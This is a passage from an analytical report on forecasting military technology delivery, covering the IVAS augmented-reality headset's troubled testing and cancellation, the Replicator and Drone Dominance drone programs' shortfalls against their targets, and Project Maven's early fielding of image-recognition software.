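Equipment can also be delivered but not fully used, a separate kind of failure that neither the slip ratio nor the delivered fraction measures. Soldiers in Surobi had all their sets by any count, but they carried the infrared sights in their backpacks. The evidence of partial use is more limited than the evidence on dates. It consists of one battle group's feedback, a training trial and the ministry's decision to redesign the equipment, and nobody seems to have published a count of which parts soldiers wore. The redesign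 is the strongest evidence because the ministry had good reason to defend its purchase.

Forecasters should therefore specify which part of a soldier's equipment a forecast covers. A forecast that French infantry would have FÉLIN by 2014 would have been mostly right, but a forecast that they would patrol with the infrared sight on their rifles would have been wrong for at least the first group to try it in combat. Specifying the part matters most for equipment worn on the head or fixed to a weapon, which a soldier can decide in a few seconds to take off.

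## The IVAS augmented-reality headset

The US Army began developing the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality headset, with Microsoft in 2018. French infantry received most of their FÉLIN sets, though they carried parts of them in their backpacks, but American infantry never received IVAS as regular equipment. The Army planned to buy more than 100,000 headsets. It bought nearly 10,000 and is putting them into storage. The public test record is unusually good because the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, followed IVAS for six years and watched soldiers use it side by side with their existing equipment.

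### What the Army wanted the headset to do

IVAS was based on HoloLens 2, a commercial Microsoft headset that projects images onto a clear visor, overlaying them on the wearer's view of the real world. The Army's version attached to the helmet and ran on a small body-worn computer called the puck. Each soldier also carried a data radio and three batteries shaped to fit body armor.

Two kinds of camera on the headset were meant to do the work of night-vision goggles. A low-light camera brightens whatever moonlight there is, and a thermal camera detects heat, so it works in complete darkness. The computer combined the two pictures into one. The headset also had a short-range wireless link to a thermal sight on the rifle, so a soldier could see on the display what his rifle was pointing at, find a target and fire without raising the sight to his eye. Land Warrior had a similar feature, which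 soldiers in Iraq barely used.

The display also showed soldiers cues such as a compass heading, a planned route and a map. An early prototype could identify persons of interest and translate text. Everyone in a company could share data over the radio. Squads would also train in the headset by clearing a building of virtual enemies without shooting virtual civilians.

### The ceiling and the cost

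In November 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft an other transaction agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) values it at up to $22 billion over ten years, including the production agreement that followed in 2021. That figure was a ceiling, though headlines such as Army Times' *DOD audit says Army's $22 billion mixed reality goggle needed more soldier input* (2022) made it sound like the price of IVAS. The Army's acquisition chief made this point in his reply to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), saying that the exact figure, $21.88 billion, covered all possible sales over ten years, including those to other services and foreign militaries.

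GAO estimates the program's cost at about $1.8 billion, roughly 8 percent of the ceiling. GAO's July 2026 assessment lists software costs in dollars and as percentages of the total, which together imply that about $1.3 billion went to buying the first two versions and about $550 million to prototypes of the third. Those two amounts make up the whole $1.8 billion and leave no obvious room for the first round of prototypes, so the full cost may be higher.

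### Approval before the evidence

The Army put IVAS on the middle tier of acquisition, the five-year fast track, and allowed two years for prototypes. It received 50 headsets in March 2019, 300 that October and 600 in September 2020. According to the inspector general's audit, GAO called the two-year schedule aggressive in 2020 and counted 15 critical technologies that had to work together. An Army research command considered those technologies mature, but the Pentagon's research office rated the risk high.

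Soldiers and marines tried the second batch at Fort Pickett, Virginia, for three and a half weeks in late 2019. A platoon of 49 ambushed and attacked a squad playing the enemy. DOT&E reported that IVAS helped during the day. Troops said they moved faster because they no longer had to stop to work out where they were, and the platoon spotted enemies who would otherwise have stayed hidden.

At night, poor sensors prevented some navigation tasks, the thermal image lagged when soldiers moved, and the shock of firing a rifle sometimes made the screen go blank or freeze. DOT&E found the headset least useful indoors, at night and in close contact with the enemy. Paratroopers and marines generally liked it anyway, but Army Rangers and Special Forces soldiers thought most of its functions were no better than the equipment they already carried.

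The next trial, with a company-sized unit, ran in October and November 2020, three months late because of the pandemic. In December the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved the purchase of up to 10,000 headsets. According to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the fiscal 2021 entry on the program by the testing office, DOT&E, the approval required the Army to fix the faults from the autumn trial and verify the fixes before the operational test and before issuing any headsets. The condition did not prevent the Army from buying headsets before then. DOT&E published its assessment of the autumn trial in March 2021, three months after the approval.

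Further trials in April and July 2021 went badly enough for the Army to move the operational test from September 2021 to the middle of 2022. Officials also announced a one-year delay in fielding, to September 2022, so the program missed its first fielding date, fiscal 2021. Roque's *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds* says that a restricted edition of DOT&E's report for that year listed headaches, nausea and neck strain among the side effects. Defense Daily's *Army Needs Firm Strategy For Addressing IVAS Challenges Before Fielding, DOT&E Says* reports that the testers still wanted a plan for measuring whether the latest headset had improved.

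### How much soldiers had to like it

The inspector general's audit appeared in April 2022, two months before the main trial. The Army had surveyed soldiers after its tests, and the auditors examined 56 of the survey questions from April 2021. But the Army had never decided how satisfied soldiers had to be before it would issue the headset. The published audit blacks out the answers and discloses only that some were positive and some negative. Program officials told the auditors that soldiers would not use IVAS unless they loved it and found that it greatly helped their missions. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

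The Army's acquisition chief disagreed with much of this. He argued that soldiers' opinions depend on fatigue, weather and familiarity with their old equipment, and so are hard to measure objectively. Soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced horses. He said the Army used soldiers' opinions to choose between designs, and that the auditors were wrong to make soldiers' acceptance the main test of whether to start production.

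He was right about the ceiling, and the history he cited is a fair warning against relying on first impressions. But the auditors wanted each program to set its own threshold rather than meet a single Army-wide score. Setting one would have forced the IVAS office to say in advance what result would count as failure. The Army's argument also depends on the new equipment being better than the old, as night-vision goggles eventually were, and the Army had evidence on that two months later.

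### The June 2022 trial

An infantry company tested version 1.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, under a plan that DOT&E had approved. The company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges: alone from fixed positions, in pairs on the move, and as a squad on the move. They used each range by day and by night, with and without IVAS. In 1996, GAO had asked the Army to make this kind of direct comparison for Land Warrior.

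DOT&E found that the company of soldiers did better on its missions with its current equipment than with IVAS. When firing in pairs on the range, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, eyestrain, nausea or tunnel vision. Federal Times' *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022), citing the unpublished full report, says that 80 percent of those who felt discomfort felt it within three hours, on missions that lasted three days. Soldiers also complained of poor vision in low light and of trouble telling friend from foe.

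Three missions are too few to show much, and the soldiers knew their old equipment far better than the headset. The firing ranges gave a fairer comparison because soldiers repeated the same tasks with both sets of equipment, but DOT&E's public summary doesn't give the number of hits. A year later, DOT&E added that it could not rate the headset's overall effectiveness because version 1.0 did not represent the model the Army planned to mass-produce.

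The full report also included a positive finding, that IVAS "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2022). Soldiers had liked the same thing in the 2019 trial, and Land Warrior users in Iraq had reported a similar benefit. Nickolas Guertin, who ran DOT&E, recommended improving the headset before issuing it widely, but did not call it a failure.

### Five thousand more

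The Army chose to keep buying at this point. It kept the total at 10,000 headsets and split it into 5,000 of version 1.0, with more reliable software, and 5,000 of version 1.1, with a better low-light sensor. A redesigned version 1.2 would follow within 24 months and go into full production. Defense Daily's *Army Updates IVAS Rollout Plan, Details Design Improvements To Address Following IOT&E* describes the first batch as a small rollout while the Army worked on the new design.

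The Army procured the 1.0 headsets in 2022 and the 1.1 headsets in 2023. The Pentagon approved the purchase too early, but the usual summary, that the Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets before the evidence was in, is only partly right. The Army committed to version 1.1 after the June 2022 trial, and then planned no operational test of whether the new sensor had solved the problem.

Many of these headsets became training aids. The Army had planned to equip its first operational unit by the end of September 2023. That month it sent the first 1.0 sets to its infantry and armor school instead, GAO reported in 2024. Version 1.1 was supposed to go to operational units, but according to the equipment news site Soldier Systems Daily, the program office later said both versions would mainly serve schools and unit training, and frontline troops would wait for version 1.2.

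Congress was more cautious than the Army. It withheld $350 million of fiscal 2022 procurement money until the operational test was over, and the program received no procurement money for fiscal 2023. In April 2023 Representative Rob Wittman complained to the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, about the headset's cost of over $60,000 per soldier. Bush replied that the fast track had worked as intended, because the Army had reached a hard test early and could adjust, according to Defense One (2023). His argument has some merit, since the Army had bought about 8 percent of the 121,500 headsets it once planned, but it would be stronger if the Army had waited for the same kind of test before ordering version 1.1.

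### Version 1.2 and the cancelled test

Version 1.2 had a slimmer visor that flipped up like ordinary night-vision goggles, and its weight sat better on the head. Its field of view was 60 degrees, down from 70. Soldiers tried it at Fort Drum, New York, in August 2023 and liked the new shape, according to Nextgov's *Army headset's latest version clears hurdle, but service wishlist remains long* (2023), and the Army approved further development. In 2025 GAO reported that testers of the early prototypes noted improvements but said "it's not there yet".

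In August 2024, two squads tried IVAS 1.2 at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington, to check how it worked with their weapons, how well its sensors performed and whether its network could support robots. DOT&E observed parts of the trial, but none of the program's events that year took place in realistic combat conditions. A realistic test was due in April 2025. If it went well, the Army would decide on production that summer and start fielding between October and December.

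The Army never ran the test. In February 2025 Microsoft asked it to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defense technology company that was already putting its own software into the headset. DOT&E records that in April the Army approved the transfer, cancelled the test, stopped work on every version of IVAS and announced a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. DOT&E doesn't give a separate reason for the cancellation, but the obvious one is that the test was meant to support a production decision and the Army no longer intended to produce the headset.

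The Army gave a fuller explanation in June 2026, when a spokesperson told Task & Purpose for its article *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* that version 1.2 had improved the low-light sensor and reliability enough, but was "unaffordable to produce at scale". The statement gave no price. For fiscal 2025, the Army had requested $255 million for 3,162 of the new displays, or about $80,000 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $8 billion, though a larger order would presumably have lowered the price.

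The Army's cost analysts reviewed the budget for IVAS version 1.2 in December 2023 but couldn't complete a full assessment, because the program office had relied mostly on expert opinion rather than cost data. By then the Army had already chosen version 1.2 for full production and had spent a year developing it.

### GAO's explanation

In its July 2026 assessment, GAO attributes the failure mainly to the Army not acting adequately on soldiers' complaints and starting production with little evidence from realistic tests. GAO's scorecard does credit the program with collecting feedback from the start. Anduril has advertised 260,000 hours of soldier input inherited from IVAS, according to Army Times.

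The test results support GAO's assessment. DOT&E reported weak night sensors and a troublesome link to the rifle sight in 2019 and again in 2022. GAO still lists poor low-light performance and the weight on the helmet among the problems that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed. The Army says it had fixed the low-light sensor, and the cancelled test would have been the best way to settle the disagreement.

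Malone (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, told a House subcommittee that the Army's rapidly changing requirements had pushed the program toward immature technologies, which led to redesigns, delays and higher costs. GAO's explanation is about how the Army responded to test results, and the two could both be true. However carefully the engineers listened to feedback from testing, they may not have been able by 2021 to fuse images from two cameras on a clear display without making the wearer sick.

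GAO calls the nearly 10,000 headsets obsolete because soldiers in an Army evaluation found them hard to wear and no better than existing equipment. The design also wasn't modular, so the Army can't update the headsets or reuse their parts. Some may still be used for testing. Army officials told Task & Purpose that soldiers' feedback and unacceptable reliability led them not to issue the headsets, a decision they made only after the purchase was complete.

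### The headsets at the Mexican border

GAO's statement that the Army will field none of its IVAS headsets seems to conflict with other reports. In August 2025 soldiers told Task & Purpose that they were wearing IVAS on patrols with Border Patrol agents along the US-Mexico border. The Army later confirmed that it had used version 1.2 prototypes there.

The reports are compatible because they describe different headsets and different kinds of use. The nearly 10,000 headsets in storage are versions 1.0 and 1.1. The headsets at the border came from a batch of about 400 version 1.2 prototypes, which the Army is using as stand-ins for the successor while collecting soldiers' opinions. A real mission is more demanding than a test range, but these soldiers were trying out prototypes that the Army had already decided not to produce.

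GAO has also used the word *field* in more than one sense. In 2024 it wrote that the program had "fielded" version 1.0 to the infantry and armor school, but in 2026 it wrote that the Army would field none of the headsets. The later statement evidently refers only to regular issue to combat units.

### The dates and the numbers

| Planned fielding date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | Trials found faults, and the Army postponed the operational test |
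| September 2022 | The June 2022 trial went badly, and the Army changed its plan |
| September 2023, first operational unit | The Army sent headsets to a school instead |
| October to December 2025, version 1.2 | The Army had stopped work on all versions in April |

The slip ratio has no final value because the Army never equipped an operational unit with IVAS. If the first plan's deadline was the end of fiscal 2021, it allowed 34 months from the November 2018 agreement. The Army gave up after 77 months, so a forecaster can record the ratio as "more than 2.2, never reached".

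The delivered fraction is zero for every date in the table. The Army bought about 8 percent of the 121,500 headsets once planned. Counting all of the roughly 400 version 1.2 prototypes as issued would raise the delivered fraction to only 0.3 percent, and even that is an overcount, since only some of them went to the border.

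## The Replicator drone initiative

The Army spent more than six years on IVAS without equipping a single operational unit. The Pentagon set a shorter schedule for its Replicator initiative, partly because it meant to buy mostly drones that companies could already build. On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised that within 18 to 24 months the military would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning systems cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. By the summer of 2025, troops had apparently received hundreds of these systems.

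### Where the target came from

Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history she wrote with her former speechwriter, is the fullest account of the planning. They write that the two-year limit had a lot to do with the budget calendar. The Pentagon had already sent Congress its fiscal 2024 request and was still writing the one for fiscal 2025, so the planners could find money only about two years ahead. A few officials checked whether the services' budgets already contained enough suitable drones, and their analysis led to the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains".

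Hicks announced the goal before anyone had chosen the drones. She had kept the plan quiet until then so that nobody in the Pentagon could weaken it. This worked, but the announcement committed her to a quantity and a date before she knew which factories would have to meet them.

Replicator's exact target is classified. According to The Washington Times (2025), even some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts never learned it. Outsiders can judge the program only against a vague description of the target, whereas anyone could check progress toward Congress's earlier goal of making a third of certain fleets unmanned.

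### How the Pentagon bought the drones

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps nominated systems, mostly from their existing programs. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the work. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led quarterly meetings to make decisions and remove obstacles.

Most of the time saved came from faster approvals. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn, by memo, that a drone meets a real need. For Replicator, they did this together on a secure call. Hicks and Sherman say that validating needs and choosing systems can take one to two years. Hicks approved the first group in December 2023, less than four months after her speech, and troops received the first drones in the spring of 2024.

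The first group included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small flying bomb that can circle while its operator looks for a target). Ukraine had already used it widely. *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous*, a November 2024 press release from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, lists a second group that included two small reconnaissance drones for Army companies, the Ghost-X and the C-100, and another loitering munition, the Altius-600, for the Marines. The Pentagon kept the names of some long-range strike drones and sea drones secret.

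One system in the second group, the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, was much less mature, with four companies' prototypes still competing. Under the schedule in the release, developing and demonstrating designs would take another year, until November 2025, three months after the release's own deadline for fielding the selected systems.

Hicks put Replicator's cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move $300 million out of accounts that were spending slowly, a procedure called reprogramming. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget six months late and included money for Replicator in it. The bill lists the amount as more than $200 million, which Hicks and Sherman say was deliberately understated. Congress never passed a regular defense budget for fiscal 2025 and mostly froze spending at the previous year's levels.

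The Pentagon also bought software, called "integrated enablers," separately from the drones. It was supposed to let drones from different manufacturers share information, coordinate in groups of hundreds or thousands, and keep working when an enemy jammed their radio links. DIU picked seven companies for this work in late 2024, about nine months before the deadline.

### Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract

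T.S. Allen, who directed the first part of Replicator at DIU until June 2025, gave the main public count. At a Brookings Institution event that August, he said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) says the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" by summer 2025, but it cites one former official and links to the same event. The Washington Times spoke to a dozen people and also put the number in the hundreds, which gives Allen's figure some separate support.

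His count stopped in June, so deliveries in July and August could have raised the total. The Pentagon has not released figures for those months. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* reports that officials declined to give numbers, cost or status. Hicks and Sherman write that they can't say whether the Pentagon met the goal in August 2025, and that it may have done so since.

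Allen also believed the program was on track when he left, and Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports him declaring success. Both of his statements can be true only if the plan left most deliveries to the end. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than half of the drones were due in the last two months or so. Such a schedule gives almost no warning of failure, because the program can still be on track when it is nearly out of time.

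Under the same assumptions, the delivered fraction was below 0.5 at the last public count. It could be much lower, since "hundreds" could mean 200 and "multiple thousands" could mean 6,000. Drones on contract don't count, for the same reason that IVAS headsets in storage don't.

### Did it succeed?

Replicator's supporters say it was meant to show the Pentagon how to buy things quickly, and that it did. The first drones arrived about nine months after the announcement. Some also went to ordinary units. According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over and later counted Replicator's among his deadliest weapons. Allen said the goal had been to get "from zero to one", and that meeting the full need would take about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

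Support for the idea also continued under the next president. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Replicator to Congress in 2025, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that a law passed that July put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the same kinds of weapons. In December 2025, the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific replied "It's alive" when asked what had become of Replicator.

The case against Replicator is that, on the available evidence, the Pentagon missed the public target Hicks set, which specified a quantity and a date. Allen offered the much easier goal of "from zero to one", rather than "multiple thousands", only when the deadline had arrived. The claim that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys weapons is also hard to check, because Ukraine and Russia were using enormous numbers of cheap drones by 2025, and the Pentagon would probably have wanted more of them anyway.

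I would score the time to first delivery and the time to large quantities separately. Replicator did shorten the time from choosing a drone to handing over the first one, whereas soldiers had waited more than a decade for Land Warrior. That comparison makes Replicator look somewhat better than it should, because Land Warrior's wait included development, while most of Replicator's drones already existed when they were chosen. Replicator shortened the time to large quantities by much less than Hicks had promised.

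### Why so few arrived in time

The explanations come mostly from unnamed people with reputations to protect. Some told The Washington Times that DIU had favored companies new to defense, several of which had only prototypes. Others blamed the slow path from a signed contract to a unit in the field, or damage to factories from disasters such as the California wildfires. One former official said the Trump administration treated Replicator as a leftover from President Biden and gave it very low priority. Another said the services cut their purchases during the handover, so DIU had to buy drones itself to compensate.

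The public documents best support the complaint about prototypes, since the Enterprise Test Vehicle was still in development when the Pentagon chose it. They also support the complaint about money, because Congress passed the fiscal 2024 budget late and passed no regular budget for fiscal 2025. But late budgets can't fully explain the initiative's problems, because Hicks and Sherman say it was on track in January 2025, after the worst of the fiscal 2024 delay.

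Seven companies had nine months to develop software that would coordinate drones designed separately by different manufacturers, some of them still unfinished. Connecting parts from different makers had also delayed Land Warrior, even though that program had years to do it.

Units also had to work out how to use the drones. *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that a service has to change its training, organization and tactics before new equipment is fully useful. Allen's brigade was satisfied but still gave DIU and the Army a "laundry list" of things to fix. The Congressional Research Service asks how many people the services would need to operate thousands of drones, and the Pentagon apparently hadn't answered publicly by the deadline.

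### The new owners

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drones from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under Special Operations Command. Hicks and Sherman cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that gave delays as one reason for the move. Some officials told The Washington Times that leaving DIU had always been the plan, while others worried that a command for elite troops would serve the rest of the military poorly.

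In September 2024 the Pentagon started a second effort, Replicator 2, to defend bases against small drones. Hegseth gave it to a new Army-led task force, JIATF 401, in August 2025, and the task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

By late 2026 the Pentagon was announcing much larger numbers. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 25,000 systems, costing about $782 million, went that year to the command responsible for the Middle East. More than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems, a category that can include anything from a radar to a single interceptor. Only about 1,400 were the kind of machine Hicks had promised in 2023: more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

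These deliveries are still good evidence of speed. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that the military's first squadron of one-way attack drones had deployed to the Middle East by December 2025. The squadron's drone, LUCAS, isn't among the systems that the Congressional Research Service lists as confirmed for Replicator. The United States was also at war with Iran in 2026, and war tends to loosen budgets and rules. A forecaster shouldn't credit these drones to the 2023 pledge without evidence of a link.

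### How autonomous the drones were

The drones that Replicator is known to have delivered seem to have had only limited autonomy. Ghost-X can fly a planned route without constant steering, and a Switchblade can follow a target that its operator has picked. Neither requires a large group of drones to divide up a task and react to the enemy together, which is the ability that made the initiative sound futuristic.

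Allen said that the Navy's new drone boats were designed to operate in swarms, which is weaker evidence than a test showing that they can. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still thought that swarming would probably need further advances in AI or communications. The integrated enablers were supposed to make swarming possible, but the Pentagon has published little about how well they work. "Thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025" was therefore a forecast about production. A forecast of thousands of machines that could coordinate themselves would have been further off than the shortfall in numbers suggests.

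### A drone for every squad

In July 2025, a month before Replicator's deadline, Hegseth set the next one in a directive calling for every squad to have small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026 (September 30, 2026). Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a soldier steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. The date is not entirely certain, since DefenseScoop gave it as the end of 2026, three months later.

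The Army was not ready for most of that time. With seven months left, Breaking Defense reported that the Army was still working out how much special training soldiers would need. The U.S. Army's *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future* reports that nearly every unit had trouble keeping its new drones clear of everything else in the sky.

Twelve days before the deadline for equipping every squad with drones, *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (Sampson, 2026) reported that the Army was closing an experimental drone battalion because it wanted drones throughout the force. Equipping every squad was still an aim. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a count of squads equipped, so the fraction is unknown. My main reason for thinking the Army missed the deadline is that it would have announced meeting such a prominent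 goal.

The number of drones may not have been the main obstacle. By late August 2026, one purchasing program had received 13,440 FPV drones, and the services were buying others separately. The program's drones would be enough for roughly one per squad, based on the Army's old plan to buy about 12,500 XM25s at one per squad. But soldiers use up a one-way drone the first time they fly it into a target, so one per squad is barely enough to practice with.

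### Drone Dominance

The program that bought those drones is called Drone Dominance. DIU runs it in four phases, each beginning with a "Gauntlet", a competition in which military operators fly the companies' drones.

The Drone Dominance Program had already shrunk by the time the drones arrived. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan to spend $1 billion over two years on more than 300,000 drones. By April 2026, the program's website listed a target of more than 200,000 by 2027 for the same $1 billion, which raised the implied price from about $3,300 a drone to $5,000. A forecaster who scores the program against the newer target will hide a one-third cut in the number of drones.

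The first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning in February and March 2026, had eleven winners. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, put the planned orders at 30,000 drones worth up to $150 million. The companies were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Unlike Replicator, the program has a public tracker, and reporters have recorded its totals.

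| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| March, plan | 30,000 | None |
| June | 20,000 | 2,960 |
| August 25 | 22,320 | 13,440 |

The June figures come from Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026), which also reports that the military had formally accepted only 1,040 of the drones. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, quoted a DIU official that month as saying it had ordered 30,000. The tracker shows 10,000 fewer, so the official was probably counting all the drones planned for the phase.

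By August 25, about a month after the deadline for the full order, the companies had delivered 60 percent of what the Pentagon had ordered and 45 percent of what it had planned to order. Only three of the eleven companies had finished their deliveries. The military had not yet accepted any drones from three companies, one of which had finished its deliveries, because the drones were awaiting inspection. The share that had reached squads must therefore have been lower than the share delivered.

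Roblin blames a shortage of parts. US law bars the military from using Chinese components, and American and European suppliers don't make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year largely with Chinese parts. DIU knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to push suppliers to expand, so it had accepted some delay. The delay is also much milder than the failures of IVAS and the XM25, because the drones exist and factories are making them.

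The drones are also mostly less autonomous than their reputation suggests. A human flies the standard FPV drone. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes a more advanced version of the top-scoring entry. Its operator can mark a target from up to a kilometer away, and the drone can then steer itself to the target even if jamming cuts the radio link.

The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, went better. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 drones tested at long distance flew 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent flew 10 kilometers in the first. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

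If it does, it will have ordered at most about 90,000 drones in the first two phases and will need another 110,000 to reach its goal. Some could come from a separate competition for reusable "bomber" drones, but most would have to come from the third and fourth Gauntlets, which should take place around early and late 2027. Even if the companies meet the same four-and-a-half-month schedule, the last drones would arrive in 2028. The program promises only to "purchase" 200,000 by 2027, so signed orders could meet that commitment. I expect deliveries to total well under 200,000 by the end of 2027.

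More money may not change this by much. Hegseth wants another $50 billion to expand production of autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). That is fifty times the Drone Dominance budget, but new motor and chip factories take time to build, and the first phase was late even though it was funded.

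## Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, needed no new machines, so it did not have to wait for factories as Replicator and Drone Dominance did. Its team used image-recognition software on video that military drones were already sending back, and analysts had the first algorithms on real missions that December, within the deadline. No other American program described so far brought AI to troops so close to schedule. But the first users disconnected the software. About five years passed before an Army headquarters relied on a Maven system for daily work in a war, and eight before tens of thousands of people used one.

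### The order and the deadline

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Gregory Allen (2017; not the Allen who directed Replicator) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of what one drone recorded. Much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

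On April 26, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created Project Maven by signing the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (Department of Defense, 2017). The team's first task was to field software that would automate part of this video analysis in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to connect its software to existing programs in 90-day sprints, but the memo set no date for the first delivery.

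That summer, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, promised to field algorithms by the end of the calendar year, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He didn't say how many units would get them, so fielding them at a single site would be enough to keep the promise.

The team met Cukor's deadline in early December, about seven months after the order and six after Congress provided money. The deadline had allowed eight months, so the slip ratio is about 0.9, compared with 2.4 for Land Warrior's first combat use. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) placed the first use at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book *Project Maven*, places it in Somalia,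 according to Kraus's review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). Manson is probably right, since officials in 2017 had reason to hide the location.

### Why it took only seven months

The first version worked in four steps.

1. A ScanEagle, a small drone already in use, sent its video to a computer on the ground.
2. Maven's algorithm, running on that computer, drew a box around each object it recognized, labeled it (a person, a car, a type of building) and tracked it.
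3. Minotaur, a mapping program that the Navy and Marine Corps already had, worked out the object's coordinates and showed it on a map.
4. An analyst checked the result and corrected wrong labels, which helped to train later versions.

The recognition software was the only new part of Project Maven. Nobody had to carry it, so it could not fail for being too heavy or for leaking in water, as Land Warrior's equipment did in 1998. Software programs can still fail, as the Pentagon's control software for GPS satellites did.

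Companies had already done most of the basic research on image recognition. According to Kraus, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video before Work signed the order. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to impress Work.

The companies lacked labeled military video. A neural network learns to recognize a truck from many examples in which a person has marked the truck. Cukor limited the first effort to 38 classes of object, and people labeled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. The team also had to build its own computing clusters, because the Pentagon's existing ones were useless for this kind of training. Allen put the cost at about $70 million.

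The choice of task probably helped most. AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, no lives at stake, and little harm from an occasional failure. If the software mistook a bush for a person, an analyst lost a few seconds. The Army's IVAS headset had to work at least as well as night-vision goggles before soldiers would want it, while Maven only had to save analysts some time. The team could therefore hand over software that was often wrong and improve it with the users, updating it six times in the first eight days.

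### What the first users made of it

A few days into the deployment, the algorithm identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. After a little more than a week and the six updates, the figure was around 80 percent, according to Government Executive.

Much of the early trouble came from the terrain. The team had trained the algorithm on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, and the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that the algorithm had rarely or never seen. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said this was why the team had to refine the software during its first five days at a real location. Software that works in one region therefore needs further refinement before it is useful in another.

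The 80 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how many objects the team scored, or how. If it means that the algorithm correctly labeled 80 of every 100 boxes it drew, the analyst has 20 errors to dismiss, and the figure doesn't measure how many people or vehicles the algorithm missed.

Allen reported strong praise from the first users. Manson found that the special operators thought the software useless and disconnected it. Her account deserves more weight, since she had years of hindsight and Allen was writing within weeks of the first use. Working with one of Maven's contractors, the operators later found that the software was sometimes useful. During one live raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

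The December 2017 deployment therefore counts as first use but not as fielding. Shanahan called it "prototype warfare", and in that respect it resembled the use of five XM25s in Afghanistan. Unlike the XM25, Maven kept spreading, reaching more than 60 sites during 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though many potential users remained reluctant.

### Suppliers who left

Because Maven relied on commercial companies, their decisions could interrupt its work. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Maven and protested, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

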